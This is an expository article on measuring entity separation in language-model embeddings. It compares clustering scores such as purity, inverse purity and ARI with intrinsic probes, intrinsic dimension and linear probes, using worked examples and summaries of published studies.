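# Cluster purity, intrinsic probes and linear probes: how measures of entity separation in embeddings compare and disagree

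## Entities, mentions and the three questions asked of an embedding space

Language models such as GPT-2 and Llama turn the words of a sentence into embeddings, which are vectors, or ordered lists of numbers. These numbers are coordinates, so each piece of text becomes a point in a space that may have thousands of dimensions. Entity separation means that the points a model computes for one particular person, place or organisation stand apart from the points for all other entities. Researchers measure it by scoring clusters, counting dimensions or training a simple classifier, and these methods can disagree about the same model.

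### Embeddings and layers

Before the model runs, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) gives the example of "Eiffel tower", which becomes "Eif", "fel" and "tower". The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a fixed table and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

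Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer layer as two updates to a running vector. First, an attention module brings in information from other tokens. Then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds each result to the running vector, so the vector after layer 8 equals the starting vector plus the contributions of the first eight layers.

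The token "Oxford" starts from the same entry in the embedding table in every sentence. Attention at each layer then adds information from the surrounding words to its vector. A model therefore has a different embedding space at every layer, and a measure of entity separation can give a different number at each. Papers also call these embeddings hidden states, activations or representations.

### One vector for a mention of several words

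An entity is a particular thing in the world, such as a person, place or organisation. A mention is a stretch of text that refers to one. To compare mentions, researchers need a single vector for each, but a mention of three tokens has three vectors at every layer. They usually take that vector from the mention's own tokens. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) offers some support for this choice. In its experiments, information about an entity's state, such as whether a chest is open, was roughly localised to the tokens that mention the entity, though the degree of localisation varied with the data and the model.

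A mention is commonly represented by the vector of its last token or by the average of the vectors of all its tokens. The argument for the last token is that autoregressive models such as GPT-2 and Llama predict text from left to right, so each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. Of the three tokens in "Eiffel tower", only the last can carry information about the whole name.

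An average includes every token but obscures their order. When Morand and colleagues averaged the starting vectors for "ITALY" and had the model spell the name, it produced "YALIT". They also found that, in deeper layers, averaged vectors let the model reproduce a name's wording more often, while last-token vectors kept more information about how the entity relates to other things, such as which country a landmark is in. A score for entity separation therefore depends on how the vector is taken as well as on the model. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) criticizes work on whole passages for typically using one rule for combining token vectors without trying others, so that nobody can tell how much of a reported gain comes from the rule.

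The left-to-right restriction causes a further problem when the words that disambiguate a mention come after it. The sentences "Oxford lies on the Thames" and "Oxford awarded her a doctorate" are identical up to and including "Oxford", so an autoregressive model computes the same vector for that word in both, at every layer. No measure applied to these vectors could distinguish the city from the university.

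Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, proposed a simple remedy: give the model the text twice and take the vectors from the second copy. Attention at the second "Oxford" can reach the whole first copy, including the words that follow the name. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used this method in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, the most direct study of entity separation so far. For example, they entered "Alice went to Paris" twice and kept the vector of the second "Alice". Models such as BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, do not need the repetition.

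### Why grouping by entity is hard

A name is ambiguous when it can refer to several entities. In the data that Sakata and colleagues used, "Oxford" refers 26 times to the city, 13 times to the university, 6 times to a town in Mississippi and 6 times to a parliamentary constituency. "Ohio" is much less ambiguous, since it refers to the state 198 times and the river 12 times. Sakata and colleagues measure ambiguity by entropy, which rises as a name's uses spread more evenly over its possible referents.

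Variability is the reverse, where one entity has several names. "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" refer to the same rugby team but are spelled very differently. Names for the Emmy Awards, such as "Emmy" and "Emmys", vary far less. The grade for variability is the average number of single-character edits needed to turn one of an entity's names into another, relative to the length of the longer name.

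Variability, where one entity has several names (Pelé is also Edson Arantes do Nascimento), can affect a model's answers as well as the positions of its embeddings. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models the same factual questions using different names for the same entity. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

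A model has to separate identical strings that refer to different entities (ambiguity) and group different strings that refer to the same entity (variability). A model whose embeddings reflected only spelling would fail at both, putting every "Oxford" in one cluster and splitting mentions of the rugby team across several. Clustering studies therefore tend to report two scores: purity, which falls when a cluster mixes several entities, and inverse purity, which falls when mentions of one entity end up in different clusters. In the literature, IP stands for inverse purity, never for "intrinsic probe".

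### The three questions

**Do mentions of one entity lie close together?** To answer this, researchers group nearby embeddings into clusters, regardless of which entity they refer to, and compare these with classes, each containing all the embeddings of one entity. Purity, inverse purity and the adjusted Rand index measure how well the clusters match the classes, and the adjusted Rand index also corrects for matches expected by chance. A related measure, neighbourhood overlap, doesn't use clusters and is based on how many of an embedding's nearest neighbours share its entity.

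**How many dimensions carry the distinction?** An embedding may have thousands of coordinates, and perhaps only a few of them relate to which entity the text mentions. The word "intrinsic" appears in two quite different approaches to this question.

An intrinsic probe searches for the coordinates that carry a label. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, contrast it with extrinsic probing, which tests only whether a classifier can extract the label from the whole vector. They used grammatical labels such as tense, but the method can take any label. There are too many subsets of coordinates to test them all, which is the starting point of *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022). In the extreme case, a single coordinate would be enough. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for a similar case, in which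 individual neurons respond to one entity, such as the FBI, however the text spells or abbreviates its name.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary locally, and it does not depend on labels. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but an ant on its surface can move in only two independent directions, so the sheet has an intrinsic dimension of two. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances between each embedding and its two nearest neighbours. The estimate describes the shape of the data but does not show whether any of those directions separates one entity from another. The data could vary in twenty directions even if two coordinates were enough to identify the entity.

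**Can a trained linear rule recover the entity?** Researchers freeze the model's parameters and train a separate classifier, called a linear probe, on its embeddings. For each entity, the probe multiplies every coordinate of the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then picks the entity with the highest total, so the boundaries between entities in the embedding space are flat. Researchers test whether the probe identifies the right entity for mentions that were not in its training data.

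The answers could disagree. Suppose the embeddings of "Oxford" vary widely with the topic of the sentence and differ only slightly, but reliably, between the city and the university. Clustering by distance would group the embeddings by topic. A linear probe could still separate the city from the university by giving a large weight to the small difference and ignoring the rest.

### Where the labels come in

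All of these methods except the estimate of intrinsic dimension require labels showing which entity each mention refers to. They use those labels at different stages, which affects what a high score means.

| Method | Step at which it uses entity labels |
|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Only when scoring the finished clusters |
| Clusters around label-derived centroids | When forming the clusters, and again when scoring them |
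| Neighbourhood overlap | Only when scoring |
| Linear probe | When training the classifier, and again when testing it |
| Intrinsic probe | When fitting the probe and choosing coordinates, and again when testing |
| Intrinsic dimension | Never |

K-means is a standard clustering procedure that starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Researchers use the labels only afterwards, to check the groups, although setting the number of centres to the number of entities gives the procedure one useful fact about the data in advance.

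Sakata and colleagues form their clusters differently. They use the labels to compute the centroid, or average embedding, of each entity's mentions, then assign every mention to the nearest centroid. They correctly note that this assignment is the same as one step of k-means, but k-means has to find its centroids, whereas this procedure computes them from the labels. They also class purity and inverse purity as unsupervised methods, which describes the scores better than it describes these clusters. A high score here means that mentions lie nearer to their own entity's centroid than to any other. This is a weaker finding than showing that the clusters would emerge without labels.

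Labels can also be used before any of the listed methods is applied. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) compresses embeddings to a few dimensions, which it chooses using the labels so that the classes stay apart. Clustering the compressed embeddings therefore relies on information from the entity labels, even if the clustering procedure itself doesn't use them.

### What people use the scores for

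Many researchers want to know which layer to use. Batra and colleagues point out that the best layer is not known in advance, that it depends on the task and on how the vector is extracted, and that finding it normally means testing every layer on labelled data. A clustering score can guide the choice. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected concepts at ten different positions in the input and used k-means to find the layer at which the hidden states separate by position. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports its linear probe results at the layer with the best clustering score. It therefore treats those results as evidence that a linear rule can recover the labels, not as an estimate of probe performance at the best layer for probing. If the two measures peak at different layers, the reported score may understate what a probe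 could achieve.

Other researchers compare models. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) tests whether measurements taken from the layers can rank candidate embedding models for a task when no scores are available on it. Such a ranking is only useful if it does not depend too heavily on the measurement used.

The most contested use is to claim that a model "represents" something. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual procedure. To test whether a group of units represents *cat*, researchers train a classifier to distinguish the units' activity in response to pictures of cats from their activity in response to other pictures. Success suggests that the units might represent cats. But *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that researchers have taken good probe performance as a sign of the quality of the embeddings, the readability of the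 information in them, or how easily one can extract it, which are different properties.

Barenholtz (2026) reports in *World Properties without World Models* that static word vectors, which give a word the same embedding in every sentence, support much of the decoding that researchers have cited as evidence of rich internal models. A successful decoder may therefore be picking up on which words tend to occur together. Barez and colleagues add that a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, and that a low probe score does not prove the information absent. The distinction between presence and use matters in *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), a study of whether models match a person's name across writing systems. A classifier that compares only the spelling of two names picks out most of the pairs that belong to the same person, but the model usually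 fails to match those pairs when asked.

Disagreement between measures matters in practice for all these uses. At some layer, a linear probe might separate the two Oxfords almost perfectly while clustering mixes them. A researcher would conclude that the model distinguishes the city from the university at that layer if they had only the probe score, and that it does not if they had only the purity score. An engineer building a search tool that ranks results by distance would have good reason to rely on the purity score, because the tool would confuse the two Oxfords even if a probe could tell them apart.

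## Cluster purity and related clustering scores

Purity is the share of embeddings that belong to the most common class in their cluster. The score depends on how the researcher formed the clusters, and papers that report "purity" form them in two different ways.

### K-means clusters and nearest-centroid clusters

K-means repeatedly adjusts its K centres to reduce the total squared distance from the embeddings to their nearest centres. It can stop before it reaches the best arrangement, so different starting centres can lead to different clusters. Fekete and Bjerva (2024) measured this effect in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*. They described 67 English grammatical constructions by how much each of a model's 144 attention heads (the parallel units inside its attention modules) helps in judging them, and sorted the constructions into ten clusters.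 They then compared 100 further runs of k-means with those reference clusters. Mean purity was 0.77 for the model RoBERTa but only 0.50 for BERT, against about 0.28 for random clusters. Fekete and Bjerva write that separate runs don't seem to differ significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the BERT figure. In *JE-IRT*, a study that clusters exam questions, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) more safely averaged over ten runs when they checked the stability of their results.

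Sakata and colleagues compute a centroid for each entity from the entity labels, then assign each point to the nearest centroid by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. This procedure has no random start, so the same data always give the same clusters. Each cluster is named after the entity whose centroid defines it.

This procedure has its own bias, because each mention helps determine the centroid it is then compared with. If an entity has only one mention, the mention is the centroid, so the assignment can't be wrong. With five mentions, each still makes up a fifth of its own centroid. Sakata and colleagues left out entities with fewer than five mentions, reasoning that sparse data could distort the centroids. That reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and the bias helps explain why even random vectors can score well in high-dimensional spaces. Leaving each mention out of its own centroid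 before measuring the distance would be a simple remedy.

### Purity and inverse purity

Let N be the number of embeddings and n(k, e) the number in cluster k that belong to entity e. The textbook formula, given in Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, takes the largest class in each cluster, adds up these counts and divides by N:

Purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxₑ n(k, e)

Inverse purity swaps the roles of clusters and entities. In its classical form, it takes the cluster that holds the most mentions of each entity:

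Inverse purity (best match) = (1/N) Σₑ maxₖ n(k, e)

Sakata and colleagues use a stricter form. Since each of their clusters belongs to a named entity, they count only the mentions of an entity that fall in its own cluster:

Inverse purity (own cluster) = (1/N) Σₑ n(e, e)

The stricter form can't be used with k-means because its clusters have no names. Suppose entity A has five mentions, B has three and C has two, and the mentions fall into clusters as follows.

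| | Mentions of A | Mentions of B | Mentions of C | Cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cluster B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Cluster C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The largest classes in the three clusters have 3, 2 and 2 members, so purity is 7/10 = 0.7. The own-cluster form of inverse purity counts three mentions of A, one of B and two of C, which gives 6/10 = 0.6. The best-match form counts the two mentions of B in cluster C instead of the one in cluster B, which gives 7/10 = 0.7.

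Researchers often combine the two scores into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

This gives 0.65 with the own-cluster form and 0.70 with the best-match form. Some research on text clustering uses a third version, which computes an F score for each entity and its best-fitting cluster, then averages the scores, weighted by entity size. That version gives 0.68 here. Readers comparing F1 scores across papers therefore have to check which formula each paper uses.

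With nearest-centroid clusters, the own-cluster form is the share of mentions that lie closer to their own entity's centroid than to any other. This is also the accuracy of a nearest-centroid classifier, which is a simple kind of linear classifier.

Sakata and colleagues also compute both scores for single entities, which lets them relate a low score to properties of that entity's names. Local purity is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common entity, which may not be the entity the cluster is named for. In the example, cluster B has a local purity of 2/3 because two of its three members are mentions of A. Local inverse purity for B is 1/3, which describes the model's handling of B much better.

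### Chance and the number of clusters

A researcher can raise purity by using more clusters. If every embedding has a cluster to itself, no cluster mixes entities and purity is 1, whatever the model has learned. Inverse purity has the opposite weakness, since a single cluster containing everything keeps each entity's embeddings together and scores 1. The table below compares these two useless clusterings with the worked example, using the best-match form of inverse purity.

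| Score | Worked example | Ten clusters of one | One cluster of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Inverse purity | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Rand index | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Adjusted Rand index (ARI) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Normalised mutual information (NMI) | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Adjusted mutual information (AMI) | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

F1 penalizes the ten single-member clusters because their inverse purity is low. It barely penalizes the one big cluster, which scores 0.67, while a clustering that found some of the structure scores 0.70. Purity can never fall below the largest class's share of the items, which is 0.5 here, so a purity of 0.7 is much less impressive than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. Stanford NLP describes bad clusterings as having purity close to 0, which is true only when every class is small.

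The Rand index is the fraction of pairs of mentions that a clustering handles correctly, either by grouping two mentions of the same entity or by separating two mentions of different entities. Ten mentions form 45 pairs. The example correctly groups 6 pairs and separates 25, so its Rand index is 31/45 = 0.69. Putting each mention in its own cluster gives the same score, because it correctly separates all 31 pairs of mentions of different entities.

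The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. Doimo (2022), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, writes it in a form equivalent to

ARI = (correct pairs − expected correct pairs) / (all pairs − expected correct pairs)

The expected number is the average over random reassignments of the mentions that keep cluster and class sizes fixed. In the example it is about 26.5, so ARI is (31 − 26.5) / (45 − 26.5), or 0.24. A perfect match scores 1, random clusters score 0 on average, and a clustering worse than chance scores below 0.

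Adjusted mutual information makes the same kind of correction to a measure from information theory. Mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about a mention's entity falls once one knows its cluster:

I = Σₖ Σₑ (n(k, e)/N) log [N × n(k, e) / (size of k × size of e)]

Like purity, mutual information (I) reaches its maximum when every embedding has its own cluster. Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides I by the average entropy of the clusters and the classes. Entropy grows with the number of groups and the evenness of their sizes, so the division penalises many tiny clusters. Stanford NLP presents this as the solution, and it works when there are few classes with many items in each. It fails in the ten-mention example, where NMI is higher for the single-member clusters (0.62) than for the real ones (0.53).

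Entity data look more like the example than like a few large topics. Sakata and colleagues used about 160,000 mentions of about 7,800 entities, or some 20 mentions per entity. If all the entities were equally common, giving every mention its own cluster would earn an NMI of 0.86. AMI avoids this by subtracting the mutual information expected by chance:

AMI = (I − expected I) / (average entropy − expected I)

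Chance-corrected scores are therefore better for comparing clusterings with different numbers of clusters, but they have drawbacks. Sakata and colleagues computed ARI and found the same overall trend as with purity and inverse purity, but left it out of their main results because it is less suited to analysing single entities. ARI also gives large entities disproportionate weight because it counts pairs of mentions. Among the mentions of "Ohio", the state outnumbers the river by about 16 to 1 (198 against 12), but it has almost 300 times as many pairs of mentions (19,503 against 66).

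### Scores based on distances and neighbours

Purity and ARI depend on which cluster each embedding falls into, but not on how far apart the clusters are. Several other scores use distances directly, and researchers can compute them for the labelled classes without running a clustering algorithm.

**Silhouette** compares each embedding's average distance *a* to the other members of its own group with its average distance *b* to the members of the nearest other group. Its value is (b − a) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, and a dataset's score is the average over all embeddings. The score is near 1 when groups are tight and far apart, near 0 when the two distances are similar, and negative when embeddings lie closer to another group than to their own. Roozbahani's *Clustering Evaluation* lists silhouette among internal measures, which evaluate clusters using only the data. Used this way,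 it measures how distinct the clusters are, even if they are unrelated to entities. It measures entity separation only if the groups are the entity classes.

**The separation ratio** divides the average distance between class centroids by the average distance of embeddings from their own centroid. Some papers use distances and others use squared distances, so their values aren't always comparable. A high ratio means that each entity's embeddings are close together relative to the distances between entities. Because the ratio is computed from averages, it can be high even when two entities, such as the two Oxfords, overlap.

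The separation ratio and the silhouette can both be very low for classes that hardly overlap. Suppose that the embeddings of two entities scatter around their centroids with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and that the centroids are 10 units apart. A mention ends up nearer to the wrong centroid only if it strays more than 5 standard deviations toward it, which happens less than once in a million mentions. But the deviations in all the dimensions add up, so a typical mention is 64 units from its own centroid. The separation ratio is then about 0.16 and the silhouette about 0.006, so a low value alone does not show that a model confuses the entities.

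**The generalized discrimination value (GDV)** tries to make such distances comparable across layers of different widths. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) introduced it for image networks. The method first rescales every coordinate to the same standard deviation of one half. It then averages the distances within each class and the distances between each pair of classes, and takes the difference:

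GDV = (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes) / √D

Here D is the ambient dimension. Lower values mean better separation, and randomly shuffled labels give 0. *Hidden Classification Layers* (2023), which used the measure to test whether a change to image networks made classes easier to separate, gives a value of −1.0 for perfectly separable classes. The formula reaches −1.0 for two equally large classes if each has shrunk to a single point and the two points differ in every coordinate. With ten equally large classes, as in one of the image collections that study used, the lowest possible value is about −0.75, and with thousands of equally common entities it is about −0.71. The value is higher still if the classes are perfectly separable but haven't shrunk to points. The GDV is useful for comparing layers on the same data, but it depends more on the number of classes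 than its inventors intended.

The rescaling also gives a coordinate that hardly varies as much weight as one that varies a great deal, so the GDV is lowest when classes differ in many coordinates. If only two of 4,096 coordinates distinguish the entities, the other 4,094 add as much to distances within classes as to distances between them, and the value stays near 0.

**Neighbourhood overlap** is the share of an embedding's *k* nearest neighbours that have the same label as it, averaged over all embeddings in the dataset. Doimo applied it to 90,000 photographs, 300 in each of 300 categories, with *k* = 30. Unlike the separation ratio, it doesn't require a class to form one compact group. If mentions of Oxford University in texts about sport formed one cluster and those in texts about research formed another, neighbourhood overlap could still be 1, even though the centroid of all the mentions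 might lie in empty space between the two clusters.

A large *k* limits the overlap score for entities with few mentions. If an entity has five mentions, each has only four possible correct neighbours, so with k = 30 its overlap can't exceed 4/30, or 0.13. Doimo found similar patterns over a wide range of *k*, but every category in that dataset had the same number of images. For entity data, *k* has to stay below the number of mentions of the rarest entity, or the score will partly measure how common the entities are.

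### Density-peak clustering

K-means assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, so it tends to cut the space into compact blocks and handles long or curved groups poorly. It also returns K clusters even if the data form a single cloud. Density-peak clustering instead identifies regions where embeddings are crowded together. Doimo's version has five steps.

1. Estimate the density around each embedding. If the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour is *r*, the density is k divided by N times the volume of a ball of radius *r*. The volume depends on the number of dimensions, and the method uses the intrinsic dimension of the data, because the embeddings occupy far fewer directions than the vector has coordinates.
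2. Find the peaks. An embedding is a peak if it is denser than all its *k* nearest neighbours and is not itself among the *k* nearest neighbours of any denser embedding.
3. Assign the rest. Each remaining embedding joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour of higher density, so following these links always leads uphill to a peak.
4. Find the saddle between each pair of neighbouring clusters, which is the densest point on their border. It corresponds to the pass between two mountains.
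5. Merge clusters whose peaks barely rise above the saddle, since such small bumps can arise by chance in a finite sample. Repeat until every remaining peak stands out clearly.

The fifth step compares the difference in log density between the peak and the saddle with Z times the statistical error of the two estimates, where Z is a confidence setting. With k = 30 and Z = 1, a peak survives if it is at least about 2.9 times as dense as the saddle. A higher Z leaves fewer clusters.

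The method uses no entity labels and no random starting centres, and the researcher does not fix the number of clusters in advance, although the choice of *k* and Z influences how many survive. Doimo describes a refinement that picks *k* separately for each embedding by enlarging the neighbourhood until the density within it is no longer constant. After clustering, Doimo computes ARI between the surviving clusters and the image categories. A high value is stronger evidence than a high score for nearest-centroid clusters, because the clustering did not depend on the categories.

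Density peaks need plenty of data. A category with 300 images can form a peak that stands out among groups of 30 neighbours, but an entity with five mentions can't, however well a model separates it. The method would at best find groups of related entities if applied to typical entity data with these settings.

### Choices that change the scores

**The number of clusters.** Researchers who use k-means often set K to the number of classes. Yao and colleagues set it to 57, the number of subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions for testing language models. They clustered embeddings from a small network that they had trained to predict which language models answer which questions correctly. Purity was 0.35 or 0.37 and inverse purity 0.25 or 0.27, depending on the text encoder that supplied the network's input. They concluded that the clusters were fairly coherent but that many subjects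 were spread over several clusters. When they varied K from 37 to 87, NMI stayed moderate throughout, so their conclusion that the clusters partly match the subjects doesn't depend on choosing K = 57. Reporting a range of K is good practice because purity tends to rise with K.

**Distance and normalisation.** Euclidean distance depends on both the direction and the length of the vectors, and coordinates with a large spread dominate it. Cosine similarity depends only on direction. Scaling every vector to length 1 makes the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors equal to 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the two measures then rank neighbours identically. In the embeddings of Yao and colleagues, direction represents a question's topic and length represents its difficulty. They scaled the vectors before clustering and so grouped questions by topic. Without scaling, an easy and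 a hard question about the same topic could have ended up in different clusters. Researchers who study entities also have to decide whether to scale their vectors, usually without knowing what length represents.

**Class imbalance.** Purity and inverse purity give every mention equal weight, so common entities dominate the scores. If a model put all 210 mentions of "Ohio" into one cluster, purity would be 198/210 = 0.94, even though the model had not separated the river from the state. ARI for the same clustering is 0. Imbalance also affects the gap between purity and inverse purity. When clusters are similar in size and classes are not, a large class has to spread over several clusters, which lowers inverse purity but not purity. Part of the gap that Yao and colleagues report could come from subjects with unequal numbers of questions. An unweighted average of per-entity scores shows how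 the model handles rare entities, but small samples make it noisier.

Clustering scores depend on which entities are in the dataset. Sakata and colleagues point out that if a model confuses Barack Obama with Michelle Obama, the scores can't show it unless both are in the data. With nearest-centroid clusters, adding an entity can lower the own-cluster inverse purity of the existing entities or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. This is because the new entity adds one centroid and leaves the others where they were, so each existing mention either stays in its cluster or moves to the new one. A dataset of a hundred unrelated celebrities will therefore tend to give higher scores than one that also includes their relatives and namesakes, even if the model is the same.

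The rule that an entity must have at least five mentions has a similar effect. It removes rare entities, including obscure people and places that share a name with a famous one, so any confusion between the two is missing from the results. Sakata and colleagues say they can't tell whether even their large collection is big enough to reveal all of a model's confusions. A purity score therefore depends on the list of entities as well as the model, and two scores are comparable only if the lists are the same.

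## Intrinsic probes and intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic probes can show whether information about an entity is in a few coordinates of an embedding or in thousands. Clustering scores can't show this because they use the whole embedding, and neither can estimates of intrinsic dimension, which measure how the data vary and ignore the labels.

### Searching for the coordinates that carry a label

An intrinsic probe looks for the set of *k* coordinates from which a classifier best predicts the label on held-out data. A BERT embedding has 768 coordinates and therefore 2^768 possible subsets. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues point out in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* that this far exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Finding the best set is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

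Researchers therefore search greedily, choosing the best single coordinate, then the coordinate that adds most to it, and so on. This can miss coordinates that are useful only together. For example, if a label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, neither may predict it alone. Greedy search is also slow when every candidate set needs its own classifier. The first step requires 768 classifiers and the second 767, so choosing 50 coordinates takes more than 37,000 classifiers for one label in one language.

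Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, avoided the search by training one linear classifier on all the coordinates and ranking the coordinates by the size of their weights. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues object that weights don't reliably measure importance. If two coordinates carry the same information, the classifier may split the weight between them, and a coordinate with a small spread needs a larger weight to have the same effect. They instead scored sets of coordinates by how well each set predicts the label, which required a probe they could train once and apply to any set.

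### The Gaussian probe

Their solution fits a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the embeddings of each class. For verb tense, one Gaussian describes the past-tense verbs and another the present-tense verbs. Each has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much every coordinate varies and how it varies with every other. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of class *v* for an embedding *h*:

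p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ) / Σᵤ p(u) N(h; μᵤ, Σᵤ)

Here N is the Gaussian density, p(v) is how common class *v* is, and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes *u*. The probe for coordinates 5 and 90 alone uses those two entries of each mean and the four entries of each covariance matrix where rows 5 and 90 meet columns 5 and 90. This step, called marginalising, needs no further training, so greedy search takes little compute.

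Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the probe to grammatical labels in 36 languages. They compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Their main score was normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about a label that the probe removes. Accuracy can be misleading when one value is very common. In Latin, the probe was right just over 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value would have done about as well, and the mutual information was close to zero.

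FastText usually encoded grammar in fewer coordinates than BERT. About 10 were enough for any of the labels in fastText, compared with about 35 in BERT, though the two counts are closer as shares of the whole vector (about 3% and 5%) because fastText vectors are shorter, with 300 coordinates. With only two coordinates, the average normalised mutual information was 0.306 for fastText, around twice BERT's figure, but at 50 coordinates the gap had shrunk to 0.053. In the Indic languages, however, BERT concentrated the information more, and with 50 coordinates it encoded animacy, gender and number better than fastText did.

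These counts depend on the Gaussian assumption. Some coordinates aren't Gaussian, and adding them can make the probe worse, even though extra information can't make a perfect classifier less accurate. The researchers therefore reported the best score achieved by any subset of the chosen coordinates. This makes their results lower bounds on the information present, and a better probe might find the same information in fewer coordinates.

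The method would be hard to apply to entities without changes. Case has 32 values, the most of any grammatical label in their scheme, and the researchers dropped any value with fewer than 100 different words. The entity data of Sakata and colleagues have about 7,800 classes with some 20 mentions each. For each class, the probe would have to estimate a covariance matrix, which has 295,296 separate entries for 768 coordinates. All the entities could share one covariance matrix, but the boundaries between them would then be flat and the probe would become a form of linear discriminant analysis.

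### The latent-variable probe

Stańczak and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption. They train a single linear classifier, setting a different random subset of coordinates to zero at each step. The classifier learns weights that work reasonably well whichever coordinates remain, so greedy search can use it without retraining.

Formally, the visible set C is a latent variable, meaning one that the data don't record. The probability of a label is an average over all possible sets:

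p(v | h) = Σ_C p(v | C, h) p(C)

This sum has 2^768 terms, so the method replaces it with a lower bound that it can estimate from a few sampled sets (five at a time in the experiments). It also learns which sets to sample. Poisson sampling makes each coordinate visible independently, with its own probability. Conditional Poisson sampling first picks the number of visible coordinates at random, then draws a set of that size. This trains the probe on small sets more often, because independent draws rarely leave only ten of 768 coordinates visible unless the probabilities are very low.

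The researchers tested both versions on multilingual BERT, using 29 combinations of language and grammatical label across six languages. The table shows the average normalised mutual information for random sets of coordinates.

| Coordinates visible | Conditional Poisson probe | Linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues | Gaussian probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| 50 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −1.20 |
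| 100 | 0.31 | −0.06 | −3.97 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.59 | −413.80 |
| 768 (all) | 0.71 | 0.78 | −1,067.08 |

True mutual information is never negative. A negative estimate means that the probe's probabilities were worse than using each value's overall frequency as its probability, usually because the probe made some wrong predictions with great confidence. The Gaussian probe's estimates were strongly negative on large sets of coordinates, although it tended to have the highest accuracy. It also had slightly higher mutual information than the other probes on small sets picked by greedy search. The ordinary linear probe was best with all 768 coordinates, the only condition it was trained for.

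Because the conditional Poisson probe uses one set of weights for every subset of coordinates, it understates how much information small subsets contain, which makes information look more dispersed than it is. For six of the labels, the researchers also trained a fresh classifier for each subset. With 50 coordinates, the fresh classifiers scored 0.36 on average and the conditional Poisson probe 0.21. With 500, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77.

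The number of coordinates needed also depends on the number of classes. Information about gender was more dispersed in Russian and Polish, which have three genders, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two. If this pattern holds for larger numbers of classes, telling thousands of entities apart could take far more coordinates than identifying a grammatical label.

### Encoded and used information

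Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identify two problems with the common practice of treating a short list of informative neurons as the place where a model stores a property. A neuron, in these studies, is one coordinate of the embedding. A high probe score may reflect a good classifier rather than a good ranking of the neurons, and a neuron may carry information that the model never uses.

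They compared rankings of coordinates from the linear classifier's weights, the Gaussian probe's greedy selection, and a new method called Probeless. Probeless computes the centroid of each class and ranks coordinates by how much the centroids differ on them. To separate the effect of the classifier from that of the ranking, they tested both the linear and the Gaussian classifier with all three rankings, the same rankings in reverse, and a random order. They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical label and layer in multilingual BERT.

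In almost half of the combinations, good rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its own best coordinates. In other cases the Gaussian classifier failed and the linear one did better, even with a poor ranking. For small sets, the linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. The number of coordinates found to "encode" a label therefore depends partly on the classifier.

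To find out which coordinates the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed them and observed the words it then predicted. Setting coordinates to zero revealed little. In most cases, about 400 of the 768 coordinates at layer 2 could be set to zero with no effect on the output. Moving coordinates towards the centroid of another class worked better. A successful change alters only the intended property, such as turning "makes" into "made" when the target is tense. For Spanish gender at layer 2, moving the top 50 Probeless coordinates produced a successful change in 37% of predictions, while setting them to zero produced none.

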